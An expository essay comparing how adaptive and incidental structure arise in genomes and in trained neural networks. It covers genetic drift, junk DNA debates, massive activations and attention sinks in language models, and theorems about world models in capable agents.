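# Adaptive and Incidental Structure in Genomes and Neural Networks

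## Selection, drift and training: the terms needed

A genome is all of an organism's DNA. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Both get their internal organisation from small changes that accumulate. Mutation and natural selection change genomes over generations, and a training algorithm adjusts a network's weights over many thousands of steps. Some of the resulting structure is adaptive, meaning that it exists because selection or the training objective favoured it. The rest is incidental, meaning that it arose from chance, mutation, constraint or the mechanics of the training algorithm without being favoured for a function. Biologists have argued for decades about how much of a genome is adaptive, and people who study the internal workings of neural networks have begun a similar argument.

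Some strains of baker's yeast have an intron named *omega* in one gene of their mitochondria, the compartments where cells release energy from food. An intron is a stretch of a gene that the cell copies into RNA and then cuts out, or splices, before the RNA is used. *Normal mitochondrial function in Saccharomyces cerevisiae has become dependent on inefficient splicing* (Rudan, Bou Dib and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier work in which having or lacking *omega* had no obvious effect on the cell. Introns of this type are mobile elements, which can invade copies of the gene that lack them. This repeated invasion seems to be why these introns survive.

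The other example comes from LLaMA2-7B, a language model, which is a network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. At every token the model computes a long list of numbers, and each place in the list is a channel. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave the model short sentences and examined the numbers at a middle layer. A typical number had a size of about 0.2, while the largest was about 2,000. At most four of the roughly 40,000 numbers were far larger than the rest. These were always in channels 1415 and 2533, and appeared only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. Their size varied little with the text, and across 100 sequences the largest averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. Sun and colleagues call a value a massive activation if its size exceeds 100 and is around 1,000 times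 the median or more.

### Selection and drift

An organism's fitness is the number of offspring it can expect to leave, which combines its chance of surviving with its rate of reproduction. Identical twins have the same fitness even if one dies in a storm and the other raises a large family. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, uses this definition to separate selection from luck, calling two variants neutral with respect to each other if they have the same probability of survival and reproduction, whatever then happens to them in a finite population.

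Mutation supplies the variants. It is a heritable change in DNA, and it is blind, in the sense that a mutation is no likelier to occur because it would help. The selection coefficient, *s*, measures how much a variant helps or harms: if the standard type has fitness 1, the variant has fitness 1 + *s*. When a fraction *p* of the population carries the variant, selection changes that fraction in one generation by

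Δp = s p (1 − p) / (1 + s p).

A variant with a 1% advantage takes about 920 generations to rise from 1% of the population to 99%, and one with a 0.01% advantage takes about 92,000. A variant that reaches 100% has gone to fixation.

The formula leaves out chance, which can have a larger effect than selection in a real population. If half of 100 individuals carry a neutral variant and the next generation is a random draw of 100 offspring, the variant's share will typically land about five percentage points away from 50%. In a population of a million, the typical difference is a twentieth of a point. This random change is called genetic drift. A 1% advantage would add a quarter of a point in either population, so in the smaller one, a single generation of drift typically changes the share about twenty times as much as selection does. Selection always acts in the same direction and drift does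 not, so the effect of selection grows relative to drift over time, and a variant's chance of fixation depends on the product of *s* and population size. Even neutral variants eventually vanish or become fixed, so a feature being universal in a species does not prove that it ever helped.

The strength of genetic drift depends on a population's effective size, Ne, which usually differs from the number of individuals in it. Ne is the size of an idealised population, constant in number and with every individual equally likely to reproduce, that would drift as much as the real one. A population that numbers a million for nine generations and 100 in the tenth has an Ne of about 1,000 over those ten generations, because nearly all the drift comes from the generation of 100.

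### Loss and optimizers

Training requires a measure of how badly the network is doing, called the loss. For a language model, the loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the loss. Sun and colleagues measured a perplexity of 5.47 for LLaMA2-7B on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. This corresponds to a loss of 1.70 and means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between five or six equally likely tokens.

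The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes the gradient *g* on a small random batch of training text and moves all the weights θ a little way in the opposite direction:

θ ← θ − η g

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. A batch is only a sample, so *g* differs from the gradient over all the data, and this difference is called gradient noise. Some changes to the weights leave the loss unchanged, and these move the network along a flat direction. For example, doubling the weights that lead into a common kind of artificial neuron and halving those that lead out does not affect the loss.

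Most language models train with Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published in 2014, or with a close relative of it. Adam maintains two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

m ← β₁ m + (1 − β₁) g

v ← β₂ v + (1 − β₂) g²

θ ← θ − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Here m̂ = m / (1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v / (1 − β₂ᵗ) correct for the averages having started at zero, *t* counts the steps, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The usual values are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. Adam rescales each coordinate separately, by the recent size of its gradient. If one weight has a steady gradient of 1 and another a steady gradient of 0.001, then with η = 0.01, SGD moves them by 0.01 and 0.00001 per step, while Adam moves both by 0.01. The rescaling also makes Adam's path through weight space depend on the choice of coordinates, so rotating the axes would change its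 path but not SGD's.

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, usually ηλ for some constant λ. Under plain SGD this is the same as adding a penalty on large weights to the loss. Under Adam the two differ, because Adam would rescale the penalty's gradient along with the rest of the gradient. For a language model it is simplest to count weight decay as part of the optimizer, because predicting text does not require small weights.

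### What a transformer computes

The transformer is the design behind nearly all current language models. It has a running vector at each token, the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector:

h ← h + F(h)

A channel is one coordinate of this vector, the same coordinate at every layer. Since layers only add to the vector, a large number that one layer writes stays until another layer cancels it. In LLaMA2-7B, the massive activations appear at layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30.

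In the LLaMA models, each layer reads a normalised copy of the stream, as Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*. Normalisation divides the vector by its root mean square, the square root of the average squared entry, and multiplies each channel by a learned factor. An outlier raises the root mean square and so shrinks every other entry. Mao and colleagues report massive activations near 400 in LLaMA-3.2-1B, whose vectors have 2,048 entries. If the other entries were all of size 1 and the learned factors were 1, normalisation would reduce the 400 to about 45 and the others to about 0.11.

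There are two kinds of layer. Feed-forward layers treat each token on its own, and attention layers move information between tokens. Within an attention layer, several heads work in parallel. A head computes a score *z* for each pair of tokens and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

weight on token j = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The head's output mixes information from the tokens in those proportions. The weights are positive and sum to one, so a head cannot attend to nothing. If 100 tokens have equal scores, each gets a weight of 0.01, and if one token's score then rises by 5, its weight becomes 0.60. Causal masking restricts the sum to the current token and those before it, so that a model learning to predict the next token has no access to that token. The first token is therefore the only one that every position can attend to, and it can attend only to itself. Heads often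 put a large share of their weight on one token, usually the first, whatever its content. Such a token is called an attention sink. Sun and colleagues found that, in the models they examined, the tokens with massive activations were the ones that drew this attention.

### Origin, persistence and removal

One can ask why an odd intron or an odd neural network channel arose, what keeps it there, and what happens if it is removed. The answers often differ, and much of the disagreement in both fields comes from treating the answer to one question as the answer to another. Structure is relied-on if removing it harms the finished system, whatever its origin.

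Harm from removing a sequence doesn't show why the sequence arose, as yeast mitochondria illustrate. *Omega* is one of 13 introns of its type there, all descended from invading elements, so they did not originate because they benefited the cell. Rudan and colleagues compared ordinary yeast with a strain that had no mitochondrial introns. The intron-free strain grew about 30% slower on glucose, though its non-dividing cells survived almost twice as long. The problem came from two other genes, *cox1* and *cob*. Normal yeast splices their introns inefficiently and, on the explanation that Rudan and colleagues favour, destroys many of the faulty transcripts, but it makes enough transcripts to compensate. Without the introns, finished *cox1* and *cob* transcripts rose about 11-fold and 6-fold. When the experimenters weakened the DNA switches that drive both genes, the mitochondria went back to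 normal. The cell had adjusted to the introns, so losing them slowed its growth.

A removal that appears harmless also needs careful interpretation. The review *Non-Coding RNAs* describes a collection of yeast strains in which researchers had deleted single introns. Most of the deletions had no obvious effect in rich medium, but they left the cells less able to survive starvation. For *omega*, "no obvious effect" likewise means that people saw no effect in the conditions they tried.

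Structure that does nothing should slowly disappear. Deletions gradually remove useless DNA, and weight decay has a comparable effect in networks. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and λ of 0.1, a weight that no gradient maintains halves in about 69,000 steps. If a useless structure persists, either there was too little time to remove it, something renews it, or other parts have come to depend on it.

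Researchers who work on trained networks mostly study ablation, which means removing or overwriting a part and measuring the effect, because it requires only the finished model. Sun and colleagues set the four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero at the layer where they first appear. Perplexity went to infinity, and average accuracy on a set of question-answering tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. When they instead set the four activations to their average values, performance was almost unchanged, with a perplexity of 5.47 and an accuracy of 68.94%. The model's performance therefore depends on these activations being large, but hardly at all on their varying with the text. The experiment establishes this for the finished model, but leaves open whether the loss ever favoured putting a constant there.

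Naomi Saphra studies how language models develop during training. Her 2023 essay in The Gradient, *Interpretability Creationism*, compares some features of trained models to the human tailbone, which lost its original function, and others to junk DNA, a side effect. She also warns that an ablation puts the model into a state it never encountered in training, so the damage may come from the unfamiliar state. In *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), an interview in Quanta Magazine, she gives an example from image classifiers. Single neurons in these networks often respond strongly to one class of picture, such as cats, but preventing such neurons from forming during training improves performance. This is an example of counterfactual retraining, which means training again with one condition changed to see whether the structure still appears and whether the network performs worse without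 it. Unlike ablation, this method can provide evidence about a structure's origin, but it requires a new training run.

### How far the comparison goes

The comparison between evolution and training rests on a mathematical similarity. Arthur treats fitness as the negative of the loss, so increasing fitness means decreasing loss. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, starts from the Price equation, a general accounting identity for evolutionary change, and writes the change in a population's average genotype as V × f, where V is the population's genetic variance and f is the slope of relative fitness against genotype. When the variance is small, f becomes a gradient, and V takes the place of the learning rate in the SGD rule. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, find a related equivalence between noisy gradient descent and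 small random mutations that an algorithm accepts or rejects. By the same analogy, gradient noise would correspond to drift.

The pairing of drift with gradient noise is doubtful. Drift is the error in sampling individuals from a population, whereas gradient noise is the error in sampling training examples and acts on a single weight vector, which has no variant frequencies and no fixation. For asexual populations, Grimmer addresses this by treating the weight vector as the average of one small lineage. He shows that SGD then simulates evolution correctly, but only with a further noise term whose size he derives from the mutation rate and the change in variance. Adam needs this term and a change to its running average of the gradient. In his scheme, plain SGD has no drift, and a new batch looks more like a change in the environment between generations. He objects to using thermal noise from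 physics as a model of drift, which is what Whitelam and colleagues' acceptance rule amounts to.

The source of variation differs too. Mutation is blind and selection sorts the results afterwards, while a training algorithm computes a direction before it moves. Arthur raises this as an objection to treating training as selection, but thinks it does little harm, since selective breeding also biases variation and still counts as selection. That seems right for his purpose of explaining how complex adaptations can arise in a reasonable time, but the difference matters more for incidental structure. Mutation scatters offspring along flat directions as readily as along any others, so neutral change happens by default. A step of plain SGD does not move the weights along a direction that is flat for every training example, because the gradient has no component in that direction. A step of Adam can,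 because it rescales each coordinate separately, which changes the direction of the step.

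## The view that structure exists because it was selected

Many researchers in both fields start by presuming that an intricate, lasting structure helped, although genetic drift and the mechanics of an optimizer can also leave structure behind. Biologists call this reasoning adaptationism. Its best arguments concern the resources a structure uses and its effect on performance.

### Costs and optimality models

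Building, copying and running a feature takes energy and materials. Suppose a useless organ lowers its owner's fitness by 1%. A mutant without the organ would have an advantage of about 1%, and in a large population its descendants would take over quickly by evolutionary standards. So if an organ uses a lot of energy and materials and has still lasted for millions of years, its benefits presumably at least make up for that burden. The case for selection is stronger when the organ is complex. Genetic drift fixes variants regardless of what they do, so it is very unlikely to assemble many parts that work only together, such as the lens, iris and retina of an eye, or to keep them working as mutations accumulate.

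Optimality models turn this reasoning into numerical predictions. Geoffrey Parker and John Maynard Smith defended the method in a 1990 review, *Optimality theory in evolutionary biology*. The modeller lists the options open to an animal, chooses a measurable stand-in for fitness, calculates which option scores best and compares the answer with what animals do. In Parker's well-known work on dung flies, males wait at fresh dung for females. The longer a male copulates, the more eggs he fertilises, but each extra minute adds fewer eggs than the one before and delays his search for the next female. Finding and guarding a female takes about 156 minutes. The predicted copulation time, which maximises eggs fertilised per minute over the whole cycle, is about 41 minutes, and the observed average is about 36.

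The calculation does not use the observed average, so the near match is good evidence that selection shaped the behaviour. A mismatch would be harder to interpret. Parker and Maynard Smith held that such models test a biologist's assumptions about gains and constraints, not whether selection optimises at all. A modeller whose prediction fails can therefore add a constraint and try again, which is close to the habit Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked in 1979.

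### ENCODE and the amount of functional DNA

A model like Parker's applies only to a trait with measurable options and payoffs. Most DNA has neither, so the claim that it exists because it was selected has had to rest on other evidence. The largest body of such evidence came in 2012 from the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements (ENCODE), a consortium that ran 1,640 sets of measurements on 147 types of human cells. ENCODE counted a stretch of DNA as functional if it encodes a defined product, such as a protein or an RNA, or shows a reproducible biochemical signature, such as a protein binding to it. By this definition, 80.4% of the genome was functional in at least one cell type.

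The total depends heavily on which signatures are counted. DNA copied into RNA made up 62% of the genome, and DNA with chemical marks on its histones, the proteins it winds around, made up 56%. Without the RNA and the broadest histone marks, the total fell to 44%. The consortium's strictest measure, which counted only sites that DNA-binding proteins recognise or visibly protect, gave 8.5%.

Graur, Zheng and colleagues (2013), in *On the Immortality of Television Sets*, objected to the claim that 80% of the genome has a function, because evolutionary comparisons put less than 10% of it under purifying selection. This selection removes harmful mutations, so the sequence it acts on changes more slowly between species than neutral sequence does. If the claim were true, at least 70% of the genome would have functions that no mutation could damage, which they considered absurd.

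The disagreement was partly about the meaning of "function". In *On causal roles and selected effects*, Doolittle and Brunet (2017) separate two meanings. A part's causal role is what it does in some system that interests researchers, while its selected effect is the effect for which past selection favoured it, which explains why the part is there. Oxygenated haemoglobin makes blood red, for example, but selection did not favour it for its colour. ENCODE measured causal roles, which were presented in its publicity as selected effects. Doolittle and Brunet also find a logical error in this step. Known genes are transcribed, but it does not follow that all transcribed DNA matters to the organism, especially since cells transcribe some DNA by accident.

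Genome size gives an independent argument. In *Is junk DNA bunk?*, Doolittle (2013) used a thought experiment to ask what ENCODE's methods would find in genomes much larger than the human one. If the number of functional elements stayed about the same, the extra DNA would look like junk, or at least like DNA with a structural role. Lungfish have about 36 times as much DNA as humans, by Doolittle and Brunet's figure. If all of it is functional, either lungfish are far more complicated than humans or they use much more DNA to do the same work.

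Palazzo and Gregory (2014), in *The Case for Junk DNA*, make the same point with the onion test. The domestic onion has about 16 billion base pairs, or letters of DNA, roughly five times the human total. Anyone who proposes a function for most non-coding DNA, whether regulation, protection against mutation or chromosome structure, should be able to explain why an onion needs about five times as much of it as a human.

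Palazzo and Gregory add an argument from mutation. Each person is born with roughly 70 to 150 new mutations. If a population can tolerate only about one harmful new mutation per person, at most about 1% of the genome can depend on its exact sequence. More recent estimates of 2 to 10 harmful mutations per person raise that limit to about 10%. The calculation is rough because it counts every change to functional DNA as harmful, and the limit would be higher if many such changes were harmless.

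Mattick and Dinger (2013), in *The extent of functionality in the human genome*, argued that function is widespread in the genome. They considered measures of conservation circular, because using old mobile elements as the neutral standard assumes that those elements do nothing. They also pointed out that regulatory DNA can change its sequence more freely than protein-coding DNA and keep working. In their view, precise patterns of transcription in particular cells and tissues are better evidence of function than conservation. They attributed some very large genomes to polyploidy, which means having extra whole sets of chromosomes.

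Their point about regulatory DNA is fair, since conservation can undercount functional sequence. *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* puts evolutionary estimates of the share under purifying selection at 3% to 15%. The higher figures tend to come from methods that allow for fast-changing but still constrained sequence, and even they are far below 80%. Polyploidy is not a good defense of the larger claim either, because the onion has two sets of chromosomes and related *Allium* species differ more than fourfold in genome size for reasons other than polyploidy.

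Another defence is that DNA might help by taking up space, whatever its sequence, since a cell's DNA content correlates strongly with the volume of the cell and its nucleus. Selection could then favour a certain amount of DNA while its sequence changed freely, and sequence comparisons would miss this. Doolittle and Brunet accept that such a role is possible, but it differs from ENCODE's claim, which concerned information about genes and their control. Proponents of the space-filling role would also have to explain why closely related onions need such different amounts of DNA. ENCODE has since narrowed its wording, and *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes* requires biochemical activities to have "mechanistic roles in gene or genome regulation".

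### Reading mechanisms as solutions

Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of trained networks, often reason from an adaptationist premise but seldom state it. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. They then trained a probe, a small separate classifier, to read the state of the board from the network's internal activations. When they edited the activations to represent a different board, the predicted moves changed to match. The network's input never included the board, but which moves are legal depends on its state, so it is natural to conclude that the network represents the board because the task required it.

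This is a much better case than a transcribed stretch of DNA, because the experimenters knew what the task required and showed that the network used the representation. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) raises two cautions about the method. The first is that researchers usually train a probe on labelled examples, so some of the apparent knowledge may be in the probe. The second is that the method risks circularity, because a network that responds sensibly to interventions on its representations must already have something like a causal model.

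### Theorems about what a good agent must contain

A proof that no agent could perform well without a certain structure would be stronger evidence than any single finding. Researchers call such results selection theorems because they describe the structure that selection for performance must produce, whatever the training method.

The oldest of these results is the good regulator theorem, published by the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby in 1970. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) quotes its slogan, "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." In the original setting, the regulator sees the system's state *s* perfectly and chooses a response *r*, which together determine the outcome. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible by minimising its entropy. If two responses to the same state led to different outcomes, choosing between them at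 random would add entropy, so an optimal regulator never mixes such responses. If they led to the same outcome, the simplest regulator would use just one of them. The simplest optimal regulator therefore has exactly one response for each state.

Conant and Ashby interpreted this mapping from states to responses as a model of the system. Richens and colleagues, citing a 2021 discussion by John Wentworth, point out that the mapping may be constant. For example, someone who must keep a gate shut in all weather always responds the same way and needs to know nothing about the weather. The theorem establishes that the regulator is deterministic. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) describes a newer version by Virgo and colleagues, which covers agents with incomplete information. This version shows that an outside observer can interpret a successful regulator as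 having beliefs that it updates, but it doesn't describe the regulator's parts.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that, for almost all tasks of a certain kind, one can recover a causal model of the environment from the decisions of an agent that still decides well when the environment changes. A causal model consists of a diagram of which variables affect which, together with the probability of each variable given its causes. In these tasks, the agent makes one decision, such as a diagnosis, which does not itself alter the variables that determine the payoff, and the best decision depends on the environment. The agent must decide well after a large family of known changes, which set or shift individual variables, alone or in random mixtures. The recovered model is exact if the agent is perfect. If the agent is slightly imperfect, the error grows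 in proportion to the shortfall in payoff.

The proof uses the points at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose decision 1's payoff is 3 units higher than decision 2's under change A and 1 unit lower under change B. If change A happens with probability *q* and change B otherwise, decision 1's expected advantage is 3*q* − (1 − *q*), which is zero at *q* = 1/4. An observer who sees the agent switch at 1/4 learns that the two payoff differences are in the ratio 3 to 1. With enough mixtures of changes, the switching points determine the diagram and its probabilities.

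Richens and colleagues extended the argument to agents whose actions do change the world. Their environment has a finite number of states, every state is reachable from every other, and the agent sees the current state. The rules are fixed: taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′* with some probability *P*. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent must achieve each goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability of success. A world model here means an estimate P̂ of every *P*, and the theorem guarantees that the agent's behaviour determines one with error

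|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

To find a particular *P*, one offers the agent a choice between two goals for *n* repeated trials of action *a* in state *s*. One goal is for *s′* to follow at most *r* times, and the other is for it to follow more than *r* times. The goals call for different actions, so the agent's behaviour shows which it chose. If *P* is 0.3 and there are 10 trials, the chance of at most two successes is 38% and the chance of at most three is 65%. A perfect agent therefore prefers "more than *r*" at *r* = 2 and "at most *r*" at *r* = 3. The value of *r* at which its preference switches is the median number of successes, which gives an estimate of *P* without inspecting the agent's internals. The estimate is more precise with more trials, and the switching point is less clear if the agent is imperfect.

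The guarantee is strong for long goals and common events. An agent that achieves half the best possible success rate on goals of depth 101 must have estimated a probability of 0.3 to within about 0.09. At depth 11 the bound loosens to 0.29. For an event with probability 0.001, the bound is about 0.006 even at depth 101. That is six times the probability itself, so the agent may have learned almost nothing about rare events. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals extend only one step ahead can be optimal while its behaviour reveals nothing about these probabilities.

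Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, yet the average error of the recovered model still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The environment was tiny, but the test suggests that the result does not depend on an agent being competent at everything. Richens and colleagues argue that the need to achieve simple goals without repeated attempts could have been enough for abilities such as planning and social reasoning to evolve. Some other theories trace these abilities to particular pressures, such as living in complex groups.

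### What the theorems leave out

A theorem of this kind shows that every sufficiently capable agent contains a certain structure, but it does not show what else the agent contains. Inferring from it that some other feature of a capable agent must be useful would repeat the error that Doolittle and Brunet found in the ENCODE argument.

The world-model theorem is also limited because its procedure uses only behaviour. Two networks that always act alike give identical results, even if one has massive activations and the other has none. A giant table listing the right action for every history and goal would also contain a world model in this sense. Richens and colleagues are clear that they prove the model can be recovered from behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) moves closer to the internals. It notes that the agent in the earlier proofs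 receives its task as an explicit input, and examines what an agent's memory must hold when it has only its own experience to go on. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) likewise derives a predictive internal state from good average performance, but these results still establish only the minimum an agent must represent.

The structure that a theorem proves necessary also depends on what the agent must do. Richens and colleagues give the example of two variables, X and Y, that change together within a single time step. An agent can be optimal for every goal in a fixed environment without knowing whether X causes Y or Y causes X, but it needs to know this if it must adapt when someone intervenes on either variable. A structure that is necessary for one task may therefore be incidental in a network that learned another.

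The Japanese pufferfish has about one-eighth as much DNA as a human and roughly the same number of protein-coding genes. Its genome contains everything a vertebrate genome must, so a list of those requirements would not account for most of the human genome. Similarly, a proof that a neural network must have some structure can explain a particular unusual feature only if the proof is about that feature. For example, a recent proof shows that softmax attention needs sinks to perform certain tasks.

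## The view that weak selection lets complexity accumulate

Michael Lynch, an evolutionary geneticist at Arizona State University, has argued for more than twenty years that much of the DNA that genomes could do without is there because selection was too weak to keep it out. In his account, the extra DNA is slightly harmful, and whether it stays depends largely on population size. Species with very large populations lose it or never acquire it, while in small populations it spreads by drift almost as if it did no harm.

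### How a harmful mutation reaches fixation

In 1962 the geneticist Motoo Kimura published a formula for the chance that a new mutation eventually reaches fixation. It is easiest to follow for a diploid species, in which every individual has two copies of the genome, so that N individuals hold 2N copies of any gene. A neutral mutation starts as one of those copies. Each copy is equally likely to be the ancestor of all the copies in the distant future, so the mutation's chance of fixation is 1/(2N). If a mutation instead changes the fitness of an individual with one copy of it by a small amount *s*, and the population's effective size equals N, the chance is about 2s / (1 − e^(−4Ne·s)). Dividing this by the neutral chance gives

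relative chance of fixation = x / (1 − e^(−x)), where x = 4Ne·s.

The table applies the formula to a mutation that lowers fitness by 0.00001 and to one that raises it by the same amount.

| Ne | Size of x | Harmful mutation, relative to neutral | Helpful mutation, relative to neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 0.81 | 1.21 |
| 100,000 | 4 | 0.07 | 4.1 |
| 1 million | 40 | about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 40 |
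| 10 million | 400 | effectively zero | 400 |

In the smallest population, selection has little effect compared with drift, so the harmful mutation is almost as likely to become fixed as a neutral one. In the largest population, it effectively never becomes fixed.

If *u* is the mutation rate per position per generation, a population produces 2N·u new mutations at a given position each generation. Each neutral mutation has a 1/(2N) chance of fixation, so neutral changes accumulate at rate *u* whatever the population size. At an Ne of 10,000, the slightly harmful mutations accumulate at 81% of that rate. A thousand of them would lower fitness by about 2%, because once they are fixed every individual has two copies of each.

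### Extra DNA as a mutational hazard

Lynch applies this reasoning to genome structure in a draft book chapter, *Evolution of Cellular Complexity* (2020). A new intron may be harmless in itself. But to splice it correctly, the cell has to recognise about 25 particular positions, and a mutation at any of them can disable the gene. A gene with the extra intron therefore acquires disabling mutations at an additional rate of n·u, where n is the number of these positions and u is the mutation rate at each. Its descendants disappear a little faster than those of the intron-free version, which amounts to a selection coefficient of about −n·u. If n·u is smaller than about 1/Ne (for a haploid species, which has one copy of the genome), selection cannot keep the intron out.

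Lynch puts the mutation rate *u* between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁸, which makes the selective disadvantage of an intron between 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ and 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. *A Comparative Analysis of Long-Term Effective Population Sizes Across Eukaryotes* (Lewin and Eyre-Walker, 2026) cites estimates of Ne of about 20,000 for humans and more than 400 million for the bacterium that causes cholera. With the higher mutation rate, an intron in a human gene has x = −0.02 and reaches fixation 99% as often as a neutral mutation would. With the lower rate, the cholera bacterium is roughly at the threshold. On this calculation, selection against introns in bacteria looks surprisingly weak, because species with large populations also tend to have low mutation rates, which partly offsets the effect of population size.

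Lynch has two answers to this. He thinks the usual estimates for microbes are too low, perhaps by more than a factor of ten, because selection acts on some of the DNA positions that researchers treat as neutral. He also points out that a given stretch of DNA uses a larger share of a small cell's energy than of a large cell's, and that small cells usually belong to large populations. Selection can therefore remove the same addition more easily from a bacterium than from an animal.

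*The origins of genome complexity*, which Lynch and John Conery published in 2003, is the best-known evidence for the argument. They estimated the product Ne·u from silent sites, positions in genes where a mutation leaves the protein unchanged. Two copies of a gene from a diploid population should differ at a fraction 4Ne·u of these sites, so the measured diversity gives Ne·u without separate estimates of Ne and u. The figures above imply an Ne·u of about 0.0002 for humans and 0.04 for the cholera bacterium. Across some 30 species, from bacteria to mammals, genome size rose as Ne·u fell, and Ne·u accounted for 66% of the variation. Introns were common only in species with an Ne·u below about 0.015, and mobile elements only in those below about 0.013.

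With 25 key positions, the theory predicts an intron threshold where n·u equals 1/Ne, which is at an Ne·u of 1/25, or 0.04, and half that, 0.02, in a diploid species. The observed threshold of 0.015 is close, given how rough the count of 25 is. This agreement supports the hypothesis, although only two of the 15 species with intron counts were above the threshold.

### Duplicate genes that each lose a function

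Whole genes can accumulate in a similar way. Suppose a gene that is active in the liver and the brain, with a separate DNA switch for each, is accidentally duplicated. A mutation that breaks the liver switch of copy A now does no harm, because copy B still works in the liver. If copy B then loses its brain switch, the organism needs both copies to do what one did before, so both are preserved even though neither does anything new. Lynch, Allan Force and colleagues described this process, called subfunctionalisation, in 1999.

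If the two switches and the protein-coding part all suffer disabling mutations at the same rate, both copies survive in 2/9 of cases, or about 22%, and in the rest one copy decays. The chance that the first mutation to become fixed hits a switch is 2/3. If it hits copy A's liver switch, the organism then needs copy B's liver switch and coding part, but it can still lose A's brain switch, A's coding part or B's brain switch. Losing either part of A leaves A useless, while losing B's brain switch makes both copies necessary. The chance that B's brain switch is the next of these three to be lost is 1/3, and multiplying this by 2/3 gives 2/9.

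This works only if selection is weak, because the organism now has two coding parts to maintain instead of one. If the second part has 1,000 positions where a mutation would ruin it, and *u* is 10⁻⁸, the added burden is 0.00001, the same as in the table. At an Ne of 10,000, selection hardly opposes the arrangement, but at 10 million it would strongly favour chromosomes with one intact copy and one dead one. Once both copies are necessary, each is relied-on structure, although the organism works no better than it did with one gene.

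Researchers can use the ages of duplicate genes to look for mechanisms that preserve them. The 2024 review *Models for the retention of duplicate genes and their biological underpinnings* describes an early model by Lynch and Conery in which every duplicate has the same chance of loss at any age. According to the review, this model is a useful baseline for genes that simply decay, but it is inconsistent with mechanisms that preserve duplicates.

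### The drift barrier

Drift also limits how far selection can improve a useful feature. Harmful mutations far outnumber helpful ones, so in 1937 the geneticist Alfred Sturtevant asked why selection had not reduced the mutation rate to zero. Lynch explains this with the drift barrier. As the rate falls, each further reduction brings less benefit, until the benefit is too small for selection to overcome drift.

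The benefit is particularly small in sexual species. *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates*, a 2024 review, explains why using the example of a mutator allele, a gene variant that raises the mutation rate. Most of the mutations it causes are on other chromosomes, and reproduction soon separates them from it by reshuffling DNA. The selection against a mutator is therefore roughly the harm from the mutations it causes in a single generation. If it adds one harmful mutation per 100 offspring, and each lowers fitness by 0.1%, its selection coefficient is about −0.00001. Based on the table, drift can easily carry such an allele to fixation when Ne is 10,000, but not when Ne is 10 million.

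Species with smaller populations should therefore have higher mutation rates. In 2010, Lynch reported a strong inverse relation between Ne and the mutation rate. Two years later, Way Sung, Lynch and colleagues added that the amount of coding DNA also matters, because a larger target makes each increase in the mutation rate more harmful. This would explain why some single-celled eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus) have lower rates per position than bacteria. According to a 2026 review, *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type*, rates in vertebrates are two to three orders of magnitude higher than in single-celled eukaryotes, as predicted. The review finds the evidence within mammals less clear, partly because Ne varies much less among them.

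Errors in measuring the mutation rate would also generate some inverse relation between the rate and Ne. Researchers often estimate Ne by dividing genetic diversity by the mutation rate, so an overestimate of the rate produces an underestimate of Ne. Lewin and Eyre-Walker note that two analyses of the same parents and child can give mutation rates that differ twofold. A twofold difference is tiny next to a thousandfold range, but it could matter in comparisons within mammals.

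*Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* (2022) reports an experiment on haploid asexual populations that counts against another possible answer to Sturtevant, that cells have reached a physical limit on accuracy. Some populations lacked one of the cell's systems for repairing DNA errors and could not regain it, but they soon evolved lower mutation rates by other routes. The cells evidently had unused ways to copy DNA more accurately, which fits the drift barrier better than a physical limit, although they started with an artificially high mutation rate.

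Other findings leave more room for alternative explanations. *Low Base-Substitution Mutation Rate but High Rate of Slippage Mutations* (2020) measured a mutation rate in the slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* similar to those of two other single-celled eukaryotes, even though their population sizes and genome sizes appear to differ. It suggests that the slime mould's genome size weakens selection for accuracy. That may be right, but a hypothesis with two adjustable quantities would be hard to refute with only three species. *Population size interacts with reproductive longevity to shape the germline mutation rate* (2024) adds that the length of reproductive life also influences the rate. *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* (2021) gives selection a larger role, noting that beneficial mutations favour a higher rate and that proofreading and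 repair take time and energy. On that explanation, the mutation rate stays above zero because a lower one would bring no net benefit.

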